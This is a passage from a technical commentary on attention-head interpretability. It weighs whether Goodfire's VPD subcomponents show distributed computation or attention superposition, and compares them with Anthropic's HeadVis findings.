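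The OV circuits give only faint evidence about whether the heads have a joint purpose. The researchers measured the overlap between the directions two heads read from, and between the directions they write to, giving more weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot. Without that weighting, two random heads of this size would score about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the heads that attend to recent tokens, the read overlap was about the same as for random matrices or slightly lower, and the write overlap was about the same or slightly higher.

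The researchers suggest that the heads may work together, each carrying different information forward from recent tokens. That is plausible, since together they could then carry more than one head can. But unrelated heads that happen to attend to recent tokens would give similar numbers. Restricting the data to tokens where K329 is important doesn't help distinguish these explanations, because K329 is important on nearly all tokens.

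The model is also small, and the case studies cover only one of its four layers. The evidence that Q316 and K329 direct attention to recent tokens in several heads is strong for this model, but whether those heads form one functional unit is still open.

### Distributed computation or superposition

Goodfire's *Paper Summary* calls VPD the first method that can automatically find attention computations spanning several heads. This seems inconsistent with multi-token transcoders, whose features each have a learned mixture of heads. VPD's more distinctive contribution is that it also explains part of the attention pattern, using the original weights.

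The VPD team reserves the term "attention superposition" for layers that implement more computations than the number of heads they are spread over, and doesn't apply it to its own results. Three heads that share one computation are doing distributed computation, and it would become superposition if they shared four. Attention to recent tokens is a single behaviour that involves most of the six heads in layer 1, so by itself it counts only as distributed computation.

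Counting subcomponents can't settle which unit of analysis to use. Layer 1 has far more query–key pairs than heads, but a single 128-dimensional head can carry out several behaviours on its own, as the line-width head in Claude 3.5 Haiku may do. A single behaviour can also use more than one pair, as the overlap between K218 and K485 shows.

Anthropic's researchers have been more willing to use the word "superposition". In April 2025, Jermyn and colleagues reported "significant evidence of attention superposition", although they asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. On 4 May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote in HeadVis that they had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". Goodfire announced the VPD results a day later. The VPD paper thanks three of the HeadVis researchers for technical discussions, but the HeadVis statement isn't a published response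 to the VPD results.

Luger and colleagues' stricter test rules out even the heads that together help Claude 3.5 Haiku break lines, because each one can be understood by itself. Attention to recent tokens in the VPD model would probably fail for the same reason, since it is easy to see what head 1.1 mostly does. The linking-verb pairs are also a weak candidate, because they are concentrated in two heads. Attention to syntax boundaries comes closest to passing, but one can describe the range of most of the heads involved separately.

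Luger and colleagues think many attention behaviours may need two to six dimensions, and some may need nearly as many as a whole head has. VPD's subcomponents, by contrast, have one dimension each. A later clustering step can combine them, but it only groups subcomponents that are important at the same token position. The query and key parts of an induction head often matter at different positions, so this step could easily leave them separate.

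To show that a subcomponent such as Q316 is one unit, the VPD team would need evidence from later in the model. Suppose two heads each write 1 along some direction when active, and a later neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1.5) from their outputs a and b. The neuron outputs 0.5 when both heads are active, and 0 when only one is. Finding a neuron like this would show that the model uses the heads' outputs jointly. To argue for superposition, the team would need to find more behaviours of this kind than there are heads. Finding the same subcomponents in repeated runs and in larger models would also help.

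Anthropic's evidence, by contrast, shows that units that mix heads fit the attention layers better, but nobody has yet traced one of them to a specific behaviour that passes the stricter test. The lack of an example doesn't count strongly against superposition, because a behaviour made up of weak contributions from many heads would be easy to miss with HeadVis, which shows one head at a time and usually starts from the text where that head is most active.
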